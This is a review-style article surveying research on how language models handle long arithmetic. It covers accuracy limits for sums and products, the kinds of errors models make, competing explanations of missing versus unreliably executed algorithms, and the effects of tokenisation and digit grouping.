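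In the tests by Hou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash added 79-digit numbers correctly half the time, but it gets half of its products right at a load that corresponds to fewer than four digits. The number of steps can't explain the gap, because a four-digit product takes 16 small products and some adding up, while a 79-digit sum takes 79 column sums. The order in which the model writes the digits probably matters more, since the first digit of a product is much harder to work out than the first digit of a sum. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

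Unlike the other models Balter and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any format up to a load of 100, so they extended its test to 400. It began to make mistakes at about 360, the load of the ten-digit multiplication 1632178320 × 5683473970. It also wrote at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour per format, while they took minutes. Its longer working is the obvious explanation for its accuracy, though it may also be a better model in other respects. Kreitner and colleagues had already found that varying how much a single model reasoned had a large effect on its accuracy.

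#### Words, pictures and speech

Balter and colleagues presented each multiplication problem as typed numerals, as number words, as a picture of either and, for some models, as speech. In a separate check, the models recognised the numbers with more than 99 per cent accuracy in every format, so when a model did worse on a picture, the extra errors came mostly from the calculation.

The format made little difference to most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its halfway point at a load between 52 and 55 in all five formats, including speech. Pictures of number words were the hardest format, especially for two of the stronger models. Grok 4.20's halfway point dropped from 70 for typed numerals to 51 for these pictures, and GPT-5.4's dropped from 69 to 61. Once a calculator has read two numbers correctly, it multiplies them the same way whatever their original format. These two models apparently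 don't, perhaps because they must convert the words to digits while multiplying.

#### Which method do the models prefer?

Balter and colleagues also tried to find out whether models tend to use long multiplication, split one of the numbers into parts, or round and then correct. They used two of Alibaba's Qwen models, for which they could measure the probability the model assigns to any text. After each problem they inserted an opening line typical of one method, such as an instruction to start with the units, and measured how improbable the line was under the model.

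Lines about splitting an operand were the least surprising of the three on average, for both models and for both typed and pictured problems. The preference is weak, because the smaller model's scores for the three methods were close together on typed problems, and all three were more surprising to the larger model than a neutral line about solving the problem step by step. The researchers note that this test doesn't directly reveal what algorithm a model uses internally. A sentence about splitting numbers could be unsurprising to a model that calculates another way.

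They then trained each model to use one method at a time. They gave it about 1,000 worked examples, stored what it learned in a small set of additional weights, and tested it on 144 new problems. Across the three methods, 113 of the smaller model's answers went from right to wrong after training, and one went from wrong to right. For the larger model, the counts were 117 and four. Each model lost about half of its previously correct answers.

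Balter and colleagues conclude that the untrained models already choose between methods, and that this works better than using any single method. Their control experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that a short course of artificial examples disrupted whatever the models were doing before, regardless of method. In that experiment, training on the format of worked solutions, with no particular method in them, also made the models worse far more often than better.

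The researchers also compared how the extra training had changed the weights. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the changes for different methods had a similarity of 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger, which the researchers read as a sign that the methods use different parts of the network. But repeating the training for the same method with a different random seed gave similarities of only 0.26 and 0.15. The gap is small, so this is limited evidence that the models keep separate procedures for separate methods.

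### Reasoning models and longer products

Researchers often map a model's limits on a grid, with the length of one operand along the top and the length of the other down the side. In an unfinished report from May 2024, Somani (2024) generated ten random problems for every pair of lengths and used the same numbers for addition, subtraction and multiplication. GPT-4o got about 60 per cent of the problems right without a calculator, although it often wrote out long multiplication step by step.

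OpenAI's first reasoning models handled longer multiplications than GPT-4o. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who had tested both generations, said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. The smaller o1-mini was perfect on four-digit operands but made many mistakes with six and eight digits.

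Some later figures look worse than these but come from models that do not reason at length. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven such models to multiply numbers step by step, with 50 problems each for operands of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100 per cent up to eight digits, but all seven models scored zero at 15.

Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5 per cent of the correct one, so a good estimate of the first three or four digits was enough to pass. The perfect scores therefore do not mean that the models got every digit right. The zeros are more informative, because even a rough estimate would have passed. A model could get zero by writing an answer with the wrong number of digits, or by running out of room before it reached an answer. Patil and colleagues write that 15-digit products are far beyond any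 model's capacity, but newer models have disproved this. The best three in Mohsenvand's tests solved every product, with operands of up to 20 digits.

An informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), shows the same progress, though its answer key contained an error. It gave 67 models seven fixed products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five attempts at each. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got all but the last product right, and no model was marked right on the last one. But the program had rounded the answer to that product, because the exact value, 121,932,631,112,635,269, has more digits than JavaScript's ordinary numbers can hold. A model that gave the exact answer might have been marked wrong.

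sanand0 corrected the key in June 2026 and tested newer models but did not rerun the old ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right. Three others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. Seven fixed products with digits mostly in counting order are a poor sample of multiplication, so a perfect score here is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on random numbers.

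Longer reasoning can also reduce the drop in accuracy on other number tasks. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested recent models on shorter and longer inputs for 44 kinds of task, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and converting fractions to decimals. From the shorter to the longer inputs, exact-match accuracy fell from 76.6 to 40.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2 to 50.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3 fell from 92.5 to 63.4 per cent with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4 to 85.0 per cent with high reasoning.

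The high setting used about 21 times as many tokens per request (6,247 instead of 293) and did worse on the shorter inputs, so extra working can introduce errors into problems that a model would otherwise get right. The scores combine many tasks, so they don't show a limit for any one operation.

The newest models in these tests are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable models. The limit for products rose from about four digits to at least 20 in roughly two years, so results for one generation are a poor guide to the next.

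### Division and powers

There is much less evidence on division and powers. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025 on 500 problems for each operation, but they report one average for each and don't show how accuracy changes with length. They made each division problem by choosing a quotient and divisor and multiplying them to get the dividend. Their powers included whole-number exponents, roots and negative exponents. They kept every result below 10¹⁵ and asked for at most 15 significant digits, so a question like 7³⁰ could not appear.

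These are the percentages of exact answers for four of the models, with the average number of tokens per division:

| Model | Reasoning | Division | Tokens per division | Powers and roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | highest | 91.4 | 16,165 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 | lowest | 6.6 | 22 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | on | 54.0 | 9,079 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | off | 16.4 | 12 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | highest | 48.0 | 11,462 | 8.2 |
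| Gemini 2.5 Pro | lowest | 21.8 | 100 | 3.4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | highest | 45.4 | 3,133 | 13.4 |

On division, GPT-5 was far ahead of the other models at its highest reasoning setting and behind them at its lowest, so a ranking of these models would depend almost entirely on the reasoning setting.

Ni calls division the hardest of the four basic operations. Kreitner and colleagues' results only partly agree. GPT-5 did worse on division than on multiplication at both settings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on division, with 48.0 per cent against 42.2 at its highest setting and 21.8 against 20.6 at its lowest. Because the researchers chose the lengths of the numbers differently for the two operations, small differences like these don't show which is harder.

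Models make few errors on division and powers when the numbers are very small. Patil and colleagues tested problems such as 21 ÷ 3 and 2⁷, with the same 0.5 per cent tolerance they used for multiplication. All seven models scored at or near 100 per cent, apart from a few lower scores on powers among the weakest. Accuracy must therefore drop somewhere between these problems and the 15-digit ones, but neither study shows where, or whether the drop is as abrupt as it is for multiplication.

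Long working also helped less with powers and roots than with division. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash at its highest reasoning setting wrote an average of 20,149 tokens per power or root and got 5.6 per cent exactly right. With reasoning turned off, it wrote 22 tokens and got 2.2 per cent right. Roots may account for part of this, because most have decimals that never end, and a model has to get the fifteenth digit right as well as the first.

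## Do the mistakes show a missing algorithm or an unreliably executed one?

A model's accuracy may fall as numbers get longer because it has no general procedure and relies on shortcuts that work for most short numbers. It may instead have the procedure but sometimes make mistakes in carrying it out, which longer problems give it more chances to do. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but examining the wrong answers sometimes is, because shortcuts and occasional slips tend to cause errors in different digits.

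### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from their test of long sums. Two kinds of mistake account for most of them.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted. For example, shifting 2847 one place to the left changes 2847 + 1956 to 28470 + 1956, which gives 30426 instead of 4803. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about once in 50,000 tries.

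A close-carry error happens in a column whose total, including any carry it receives, is 9 or 10. In 2847 + 1956 the tens column totals 10, just enough to carry into the hundreds, so an answer that begins 47 instead of 48 is missing that carry. In 2847 + 1952 the tens column totals 9, so an answer that begins 48 instead of 47 includes a carry that should not be there. The researchers checked only the first wrong digit from the left, which had to be off by one in the direction the carry error would produce. A digit that was off by one for an unrelated reason would still qualify about one time in ten.

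Misaligning the numbers and getting close carries wrong together account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For the other three models, the share is between 55.6 and 77.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got close carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

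Most of these mistakes look like column addition gone wrong. A close-carry error usually leaves the rest of the answer nearly intact, so the model has handled dozens of columns correctly and misjudged one. Misalignment ruins the whole answer, but it is a failure to line up the numbers, and a person who copies a sum into the wrong columns may add perfectly well. (The usual size of the shift depends on the model's tokens.)

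Close-carry errors are harder to interpret, because a model with a poor shortcut would make them too.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues proposed such a shortcut. Before writing a digit, the model adds up the next column to the right and finds the smallest and largest carry it could pass on. If the two differ, the model picks one at random. In 147 + 255, the tens digits total 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1. The shortcut therefore starts the answer with 3 or 4 and is wrong half the time.

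They tested the idea on three small open models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, and calculated that the shortcut would get the first digit of the answer right 97.4 per cent of the time on sums of two three-digit numbers. Gemma scored 97.1 per cent without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0 per cent with one, and Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5. The match is less impressive than it looks because the calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common and comes from ten of the hundred digit pairs. With random digits the shortcut should score 95 per cent, so Gemma did somewhat better than the shortcut would.

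Sums chosen to expose the shortcut give better evidence. Gemma and Mistral did well on the first digit of the answer when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, as in 252 + 163. They did poorly when the tens digits totalled 9, whether the units produced a carry (246 + 155 = 401) or not (256 + 142 = 398). The last sum involves no carrying, and a child who adds in columns would find it as easy as any other.

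The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the answer's digits from the network's internal activations as the model wrote the first digit. For Gemma and Mistral, the classifier recovered the units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, which suggests the models were largely ignoring the units at that point. Llama-3-8B differs because it writes all three digits as one token and has to work them out together.

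The shortcut should do worse with more numbers to add. Adding four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, so the carry is 2 or 3 depending on the units. With random digits, the carry is uncertain 30 per cent of the time for four numbers, compared with 10 per cent for two. Baeumel and colleagues gave the models up to eleven three-digit numbers to add, and Gemma's and Mistral's accuracy on the first digit fell, closely matching their prediction.

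A larger model shows a similar weakness on longer numbers. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o got 92 per cent of sums right when adding two 10-digit numbers and 50 per cent when adding three. With 30-digit numbers, the scores were 77 and 4 per cent. A third number also adds more digits to read and align, so these results are weaker evidence for the shortcut than those from the chosen sums.

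Bie and colleagues' data could show whether the leading models' close-carry errors come from the same shortcut. A column can total 9 because its digits sum to 9, or because they sum to 8 and a carry arrives. It can total 10 because its digits sum to 10, or because they sum to 9 and a carry arrives. A model that looks one column ahead has trouble only when the digits sum to 9, since 8 can never produce a carry and 10 always does. A model that adds properly but sometimes slips could go wrong in all four cases. The published counts group errors by the column's total including any carry, so they don't separate these cases.

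### The first, last and middle digits of a product

In long multiplication, the last digit is the easiest to find. In 592 × 392 = 232064, it needs only 2 × 2, whereas the first digit can depend on the rest of the calculation. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found the opposite order of difficulty in small open models that answered without written working. On ten products of five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13. Mistral-7B gave them 0.99 and 0.22.

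The researchers suspect that the models round the factors to find the first digit of the product. Rounding to 600 × 400 = 240000, for example, gives the right first digit with one small multiplication. This works most of the time, but it is clearly a shortcut, because some products are so close to a boundary between first digits that only the full calculation can determine which digit is correct.

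The last digit is a more doubtful case. When Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the earlier digits correctly, Llama 2-13B's confidence in the last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43, and Mistral's from 0.22 to 0.55, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones. They suggest that a model that has written wrong digits may tend to keep writing wrong ones. A simpler possibility is that the models lose track of how many digits they have written. On 592 × 392, both Llama models most often ended the answer where the sixth and last digit should have been. A model that loses track in this way could get the last digit wrong even if it can multiply 2 by 2, and correct earlier digits would help it keep track.

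Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, then measured accuracy at each digit of the answer. Accuracy was above 95 per cent for the first and last digits, but around 10 per cent in the middle of the longer products, which is what random guessing would give. The last digit was no longer a problem, perhaps because the models had been trained on products of these lengths with a space between the digits.

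We would expect low accuracy on the middle digits of a product if the model had learned a separate shortcut for each position. The last digit of the answer follows from the last digits of the operands, and rounding the operands gives the first. No shortcut this simple works for the middle digits, which depend on the most digit products. Occasional errors in long multiplication would make scattered digits wrong, but they would be unlikely to reduce accuracy on the middle digits to chance while leaving the first and last digits almost perfect.

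Deng and colleagues also looked for partial products, the intermediate results that a multiplication procedure would need. After training on two-digit products, both models were better at the partial products of three methods: school multiplication, the lattice method (which splits both numbers into tens and units), and the ancient Egyptian method of repeated doubling. Training on the partial products instead made both models worse at multiplying, whichever method they came from. The researchers concluded that the models don't use partial products.

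The digit-by-digit scores support that conclusion better than this experiment does. A pupil who has practised 12 × 30 and 12 × 4 still has to learn to add the results. Brief training on one narrow type of question can also disrupt a model's existing abilities, as Balter and colleagues found when they trained models on single methods.

### *Faith and Fate*

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that language models lack the algorithm in *Faith and Fate*. They began by drawing long multiplication as a computation graph, with a node for each value the algorithm produces and arrows from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the digits 7 and 9 lead to 63, which gives the digit 3 and the carry 6. The digits 7 and 4 lead to 28, adding the carry gives 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives 343. Larger numbers make the graph wider, with more values to keep track of at once,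 and deeper, with longer chains of steps.

GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55 per cent, and the accuracy of both fell towards zero as the numbers grew. To test whether the models only lacked practice, researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, nearly all of those up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on full written working, with every digit product and carry spelled out, gave the same result. So did training for far longer than necessary to see whether a general rule would emerge late.

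To explain the correct answers, the researchers checked how often the partial calculations in each test problem had appeared in the training data, and found that those in correctly solved problems had appeared much more often. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size outside the training set, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. The models also learned shortcuts that the mathematics allows, such as predicting the last digit of the product from the last digits of the operands. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of the graph they have seen before instead of applying the procedure.

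The matching pieces are only indirect evidence, since products with zeros and repeated digits are probably easier and also more likely to share pieces with other problems. Right answers with wrong working are stronger evidence, because a model that relied on its working would have carried the error into the result.

Dziri and colleagues' experiments have held up better than their suggestion that models of this design might be inherently unable to master such tasks without extra machinery. The best models in Mohsenvand's tests, which are language models that write their working as text, solved every product of up to 20 digits.

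### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

A similar dispute followed two years later over reasoning models and puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested these models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves and follows a simple repeating rule. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. They interpreted the collapse as a limit on reasoning.

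Some critics replied that the models had run out of room to write. Shojaee and colleagues gave a good answer to this. They said the failures came well within the space available and long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it came within the first 100 or so. They also dropped stacks of more than 12 disks from the experiment to remove the doubt.

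*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a different objection, that the number of moves measures how much there is to write out and is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is. Its test asked the same sort of models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models can state the procedure, but not that they can carry it out. Such a program is also a standard textbook exercise that they must have seen many times.

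*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that another of the puzzles, which involves ferrying a group across a river, included some starting positions with no solution. Any model scores zero on those, so a collapse in scores on that puzzle is partly due to the test's design. The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so this flaw doesn't affect it.

### Small errors over many steps

A model that has the right procedure but sometimes slips would also become much less accurate on long problems. If an answer has n error-prone steps, whether columns or anything else, and the model gets each one wrong independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability (1 − p)^n.

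For addition, the risky steps might be the close carries, which occur in roughly a fifth of columns, or about 15 times in a 75-digit sum. If the model gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, its accuracy is 0.99¹⁵, or 86 per cent. In a sum of about 150 digits, which has about 30 close carries, it would be 74 per cent.

Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, then measured how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake, which this choice of p doesn't fix. The formula predicts i correct close carries with probability p(1 − p)^i. The results followed the prediction closely for Gemma 3 27B and fairly well for most of the other models. Several models were less likely than predicted to miss the last close carry, near the end of the sum.

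This shows that mistakes on one carry have little to do with mistakes on another, but not that the model is adding properly. The digits of a random sum are independent of each other, so a one-column shortcut would also fail at random places, and its errors would be spread out in much the same way. The test also compares sums with the same number of carries, so it can't detect the growth in error rate with length that Hou and colleagues found.

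The formula is more useful for ruling slips out. If a model gets 99 per cent of three-digit products right, and its only errors are slips in the 9 single-digit multiplications each one needs, it should get about 98 per cent of four-digit products right, since those need 16. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed just beyond them. Slips can't explain such a sudden drop, and neither can the longer working, which less than doubles. This is the best evidence in *Faith and Fate* that the trained model had no general procedure, although a network that has never written a longer number may be losing track of digit positions as well as failing to multiply.

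Oddly, the theoretical half of the same paper assumes that mistakes are slips in carrying out steps. Dziri and colleagues prove that if each of n steps goes wrong independently with a fixed probability, the chance of a wrong answer rises towards certainty as n grows, apart from an allowance for errors that happen to cancel. The proof describes a language model only if the model is taking the steps, and it applies equally to anything else that makes occasional mistakes, such as a person working by hand.

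The formula also weakens the argument from the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets 1 per cent of moves wrong makes its first mistake at around move 100 on average, however tall the stack is, and has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of completing 1,023 moves. An early first mistake shows that the model had not run out of space, but we would also expect one from a model that has learned the rule but can't apply it a thousand times in a row without error.

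### Noise that grows with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits badly. They proposed an alternative based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a network gives each earlier token. To add a column, a model should attend only to two digits and a carry. They suppose that it also attends a little to irrelevant digits, that these small errors add up over the length of the text, and that the model writes a wrong token when their total passes a threshold.

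To turn this into a formula, they let c be the length of the problem and suppose that the error can point in q different directions, roughly one for each wrong token that might plausibly replace the right one. The error in each direction is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and its typical size σc grows in proportion to length. The answer is right if the total stays below the threshold τ:

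$$\text{accuracy}(c) = P\left(E_1^2 + \dots + E_q^2 < \tau^2\right), \qquad E_i \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2 c^2).$$

Only two numbers matter in the end, q and a noise rate r = qσ²/τ². When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy}(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With r = 0.0001, this gives the middle column below. The last column uses a constant error rate per digit, chosen so that the two columns match at 100 digits.

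| Digits | Growing noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Accuracy stays close to perfect for longer and then drops faster, much like the cliffs that Hou and colleagues measured. On this account, a network that gets slightly noisier with each extra digit is enough to produce a cliff, without any change of method or failure of understanding.

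Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of small multiplications and additions, choosing the best non-adjacent numbers from a list, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a dictated method, binary addition, and multiplying 7869 by numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted nearly all the tasks well.

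In the Tower of Hanoi task, the prompt gave the exact rule for finding which disk to move at each step, and scrambled the labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and failing to work out a strategy can't be the reason. Critics of reasoning models could fairly reply that being unable to follow a stated procedure for long is itself a serious limit, and the two sides may partly be disagreeing about what to call this failure.

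#### The exception

The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell with the length of the numbers in a way that no smooth curve would fit. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, does not add by one general rule.

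They tested their suspicion by dictating a method. The new prompt avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, pass on the carries, and reverse the result, writing out every stage. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models. These are the lengths at which each model would get half its answers right, worked out from the published fits:

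| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no method given | 20 digits | 19 digits | no usable fit |
| Addition, method dictated | 27 digits | 36 digits | 46 digits |
| 7869 times another number | 8 digits | 8 digits | 12 digits |

The dictated method helped both of the models that can be compared. (Hou and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Flash's halfway point for addition at 79 digits, so these figures depend a good deal on the prompt.) All three models could follow column addition when told to, but at least one apparently didn't always use it when left to choose. That is a failure to choose the algorithm, which is different from lacking it or simply executing it unreliably.

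The formula fits well, but its parameter values are hard to believe. If q counts the plausible wrong tokens, it should be small for binary addition, where each digit has only one wrong alternative, yet the fitted values are 9.5, 5.2 and 8.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on dictated addition, q is 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a count. A formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many smooth curves that stay high and then fall, so the good fits support the general idea of accumulating noise more than the specific explanation based on attention.

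#### Digits with labels

The noise account predicts that marking each digit with its place should help a model attend to the right one. Raju and Netrapalli tried this on multiplication by having the model treat each number as a polynomial. For 34 × 25, the model writes 34 as P0 = 4 and P1 = 3, and 25 as Q0 = 5 and Q1 = 2. It multiplies each P by each Q and adds the products whose label numbers have the same sum, which gives R0 = 20, R1 = 23 and R2 = 6. It handles the carries last, turning 20, 23 and 6 into the digits 0, 5 and 8 from the ones place up, so the answer is 850.

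With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat its own earlier results and those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. Flash's halfway point rose from about 8 digits to about 17, so the earlier figure was not the limit of what it could multiply. The ordinary prompt already spelled out school multiplication, so being told a method can't explain the whole gain. The new prompt also included an instruction to check copying carefully, which may have helped.

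### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky drew this kind of distinction for language in the 1960s. He separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what she says on a particular occasion. She may leave a sentence unfinished because she is tired, distracted or short of memory, which doesn't show that she has forgotten her grammar.

We treat mental arithmetic the same way. Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 36 in her head. She works out 47 × 6 = 282, remembers it while she works out 47 × 30 = 1410, and adds the two. If she says 1682, she may have misremembered 282 as 272. We don't conclude that she can't multiply, because we expect her to get it right on paper, to make a different mistake next time, and to recognize the mistake when we show it to her.

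We can apply the same checks to a model, and we need to. Otherwise, someone who believes that the model has the algorithm can attribute any wrong answer to performance, and the claim is meaningful only if some mistakes would be evidence against it.

Written working helps leading models a great deal. GPT-5 did far better on the same multiplications when Kreitner and colleagues turned up its reasoning, and Flash improved when it labelled its digits. Both results are consistent with a model that has a usable procedure but too little room to carry it out. However, the GPT-3 model that Dziri and colleagues trained on every step of the working still failed on larger numbers, which a missing algorithm better explains.

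If a model fails because noise builds up over a long answer, splitting the problem into pieces should also help, since each piece gives it a fresh start. Hou and colleagues tried this on a task from quantum mechanics in which the model multiplies two strings of symbols position by position and keeps track of one overall factor. Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway point was about 80 positions when it did everything at once, 136 with the problem split in two, and 155 with it split in three. Combining the pieces added almost no errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little under the strict scoring because it often made mistakes when it combined the results.

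Splitting would not help a model that was using the wrong rule at each position, so Pro's gain suggests that it was using the right one. The strings are easier to split than sums, though, because a carry may cross from one piece of a sum to the next.

Short but awkward sums provide a check in the other direction. A model that adds properly but sometimes slips should do about as well on 256 + 142 as on 252 + 133, since neither needs a carry. A model that looks only one column ahead would have to guess the hundreds digit of the first sum, because the tens digits add to 9 and a carry depends on the ones column. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B failed this check when they answered without working. Similar sums with more consecutive columns that add to 9 would be a simple test of the leading models.

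Asking the same question many times would also help distinguish random slips from a faulty rule. A model that slips at random should get different columns wrong on different attempts, so taking the most common digit in each column would usually give the right answer. A model with a faulty rule would get the same columns wrong each time, so the errors would remain. Researchers have used repeated attempts to test arithmetic in base 7, but most tests of long sums ask each question once. Repeating a question is informative only if the software chooses tokens with some randomness. Without it, a model should give much the same answer every time, whether it has slipped or is following the wrong rule. Hou and colleagues turned this randomness off wherever a company's settings allowed it.

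## How much depends on the way the numbers are written and the answers marked?

The same sum can be easy or hard for a language model depending on how the numbers reach the network. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, and tokenisers cut long numbers in different places. Here are three ways to split the eight-digit number 11831536:

| Tokeniser | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Groups of three from the left | 118 · 315 · 36 |
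| Groups of three from the right | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| Single digits | 1 · 1 · 8 · 3 · 1 · 5 · 3 · 6 |

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) includes the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouped in threes from the right, the operands are 8 · 302 · 080 and 3 · 529 · 456. Each token of the answer is the total of two tokens in the question: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. Other sums have carries between the groups, but the groups still line up.

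When 8302080 + 3529456 is split into three-digit tokens from the left, the operands become 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6, and the answer becomes 118 · 315 · 36. The operands' first tokens add up to 1182, but the answer's first token is only 118. Its second token, 315, combines the last digit of the first group's total (1183 after the carry) with two digits from the second's. This misalignment occurs whenever the answer is longer than the operands. If the operands differ in length, their groups may not line up with each other either.

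Single-digit tokens avoid the problem because each token holds one column's digit. But the model then has to read and write about three times as many tokens, and it can confuse their positions.

Older tokenisers split numbers less regularly. GPT-3's built its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces of text that most often occurred together, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not. Later tokenisers split numbers by fixed rules. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, and so does Llama 3.1, which splits 1000000 into 100 · 000 · 0, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token. The newer model described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups digits from the right, a choice its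 developers based on Singh and Strouse's results.

### What commas did for GPT-3.5

Singh and Strouse could send OpenAI's models only text, so they used commas to control how the digits were grouped into tokens. They gave 90 sums with operands of seven to nine digits, after eight solved examples, to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9.

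Accuracy was about the same when the researchers replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080, so commas probably don't help just because models have seen them more often in large numbers. The extra tokens, which give the network more computation before it answers, don't seem to explain the benefit either, since separators placed from the left add just as many tokens and didn't help.

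On a larger set of 1,300 sums, written without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94 per cent right when the answer had as many digits as one of the operands, but 8.25 per cent when the answer was longer than both. In nearly all of these failures the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit is the first digit of the second token, where the groups in the question and the answer stop lining up. The number of carries made no clear difference.

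Singh and Strouse took this regularity as a sign of an underlying algorithm, because a model that loosely matched similar sums from its training data would make more varied mistakes. That seems right, but a shortcut such as the one-column lookahead can be just as regular, and a procedure that fails on most sums with a longer answer isn't addition.

When the solved examples rewrote each sum with commas before answering it, GPT-3.5 did the same and was nearly as accurate as when the question already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less. So the model could regroup the digits, but did so only when the prompt showed it how. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers presumed to be a smaller model.

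### GPT-5 and multiples of three

Digit grouping still affects more recent models. GPT-5's tokeniser also groups digits in threes from the left, so a number ends in a short token unless its length is divisible by three. The model adds best when the length is divisible by three. Bie and colleagues checked this by plotting separate accuracy curves for lengths that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by three. Each curve combines about 3,300 sums, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

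Misalignment errors followed the same three-digit cycle in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. (Anthropic doesn't publish its tokeniser, but its token counter adds one token for every three digits.) When these two models shifted an operand, they most often shifted it by three places, a whole token. Gemini and Gemma, which appear to tokenise each digit separately, usually shifted it by one place and showed no such cycle.

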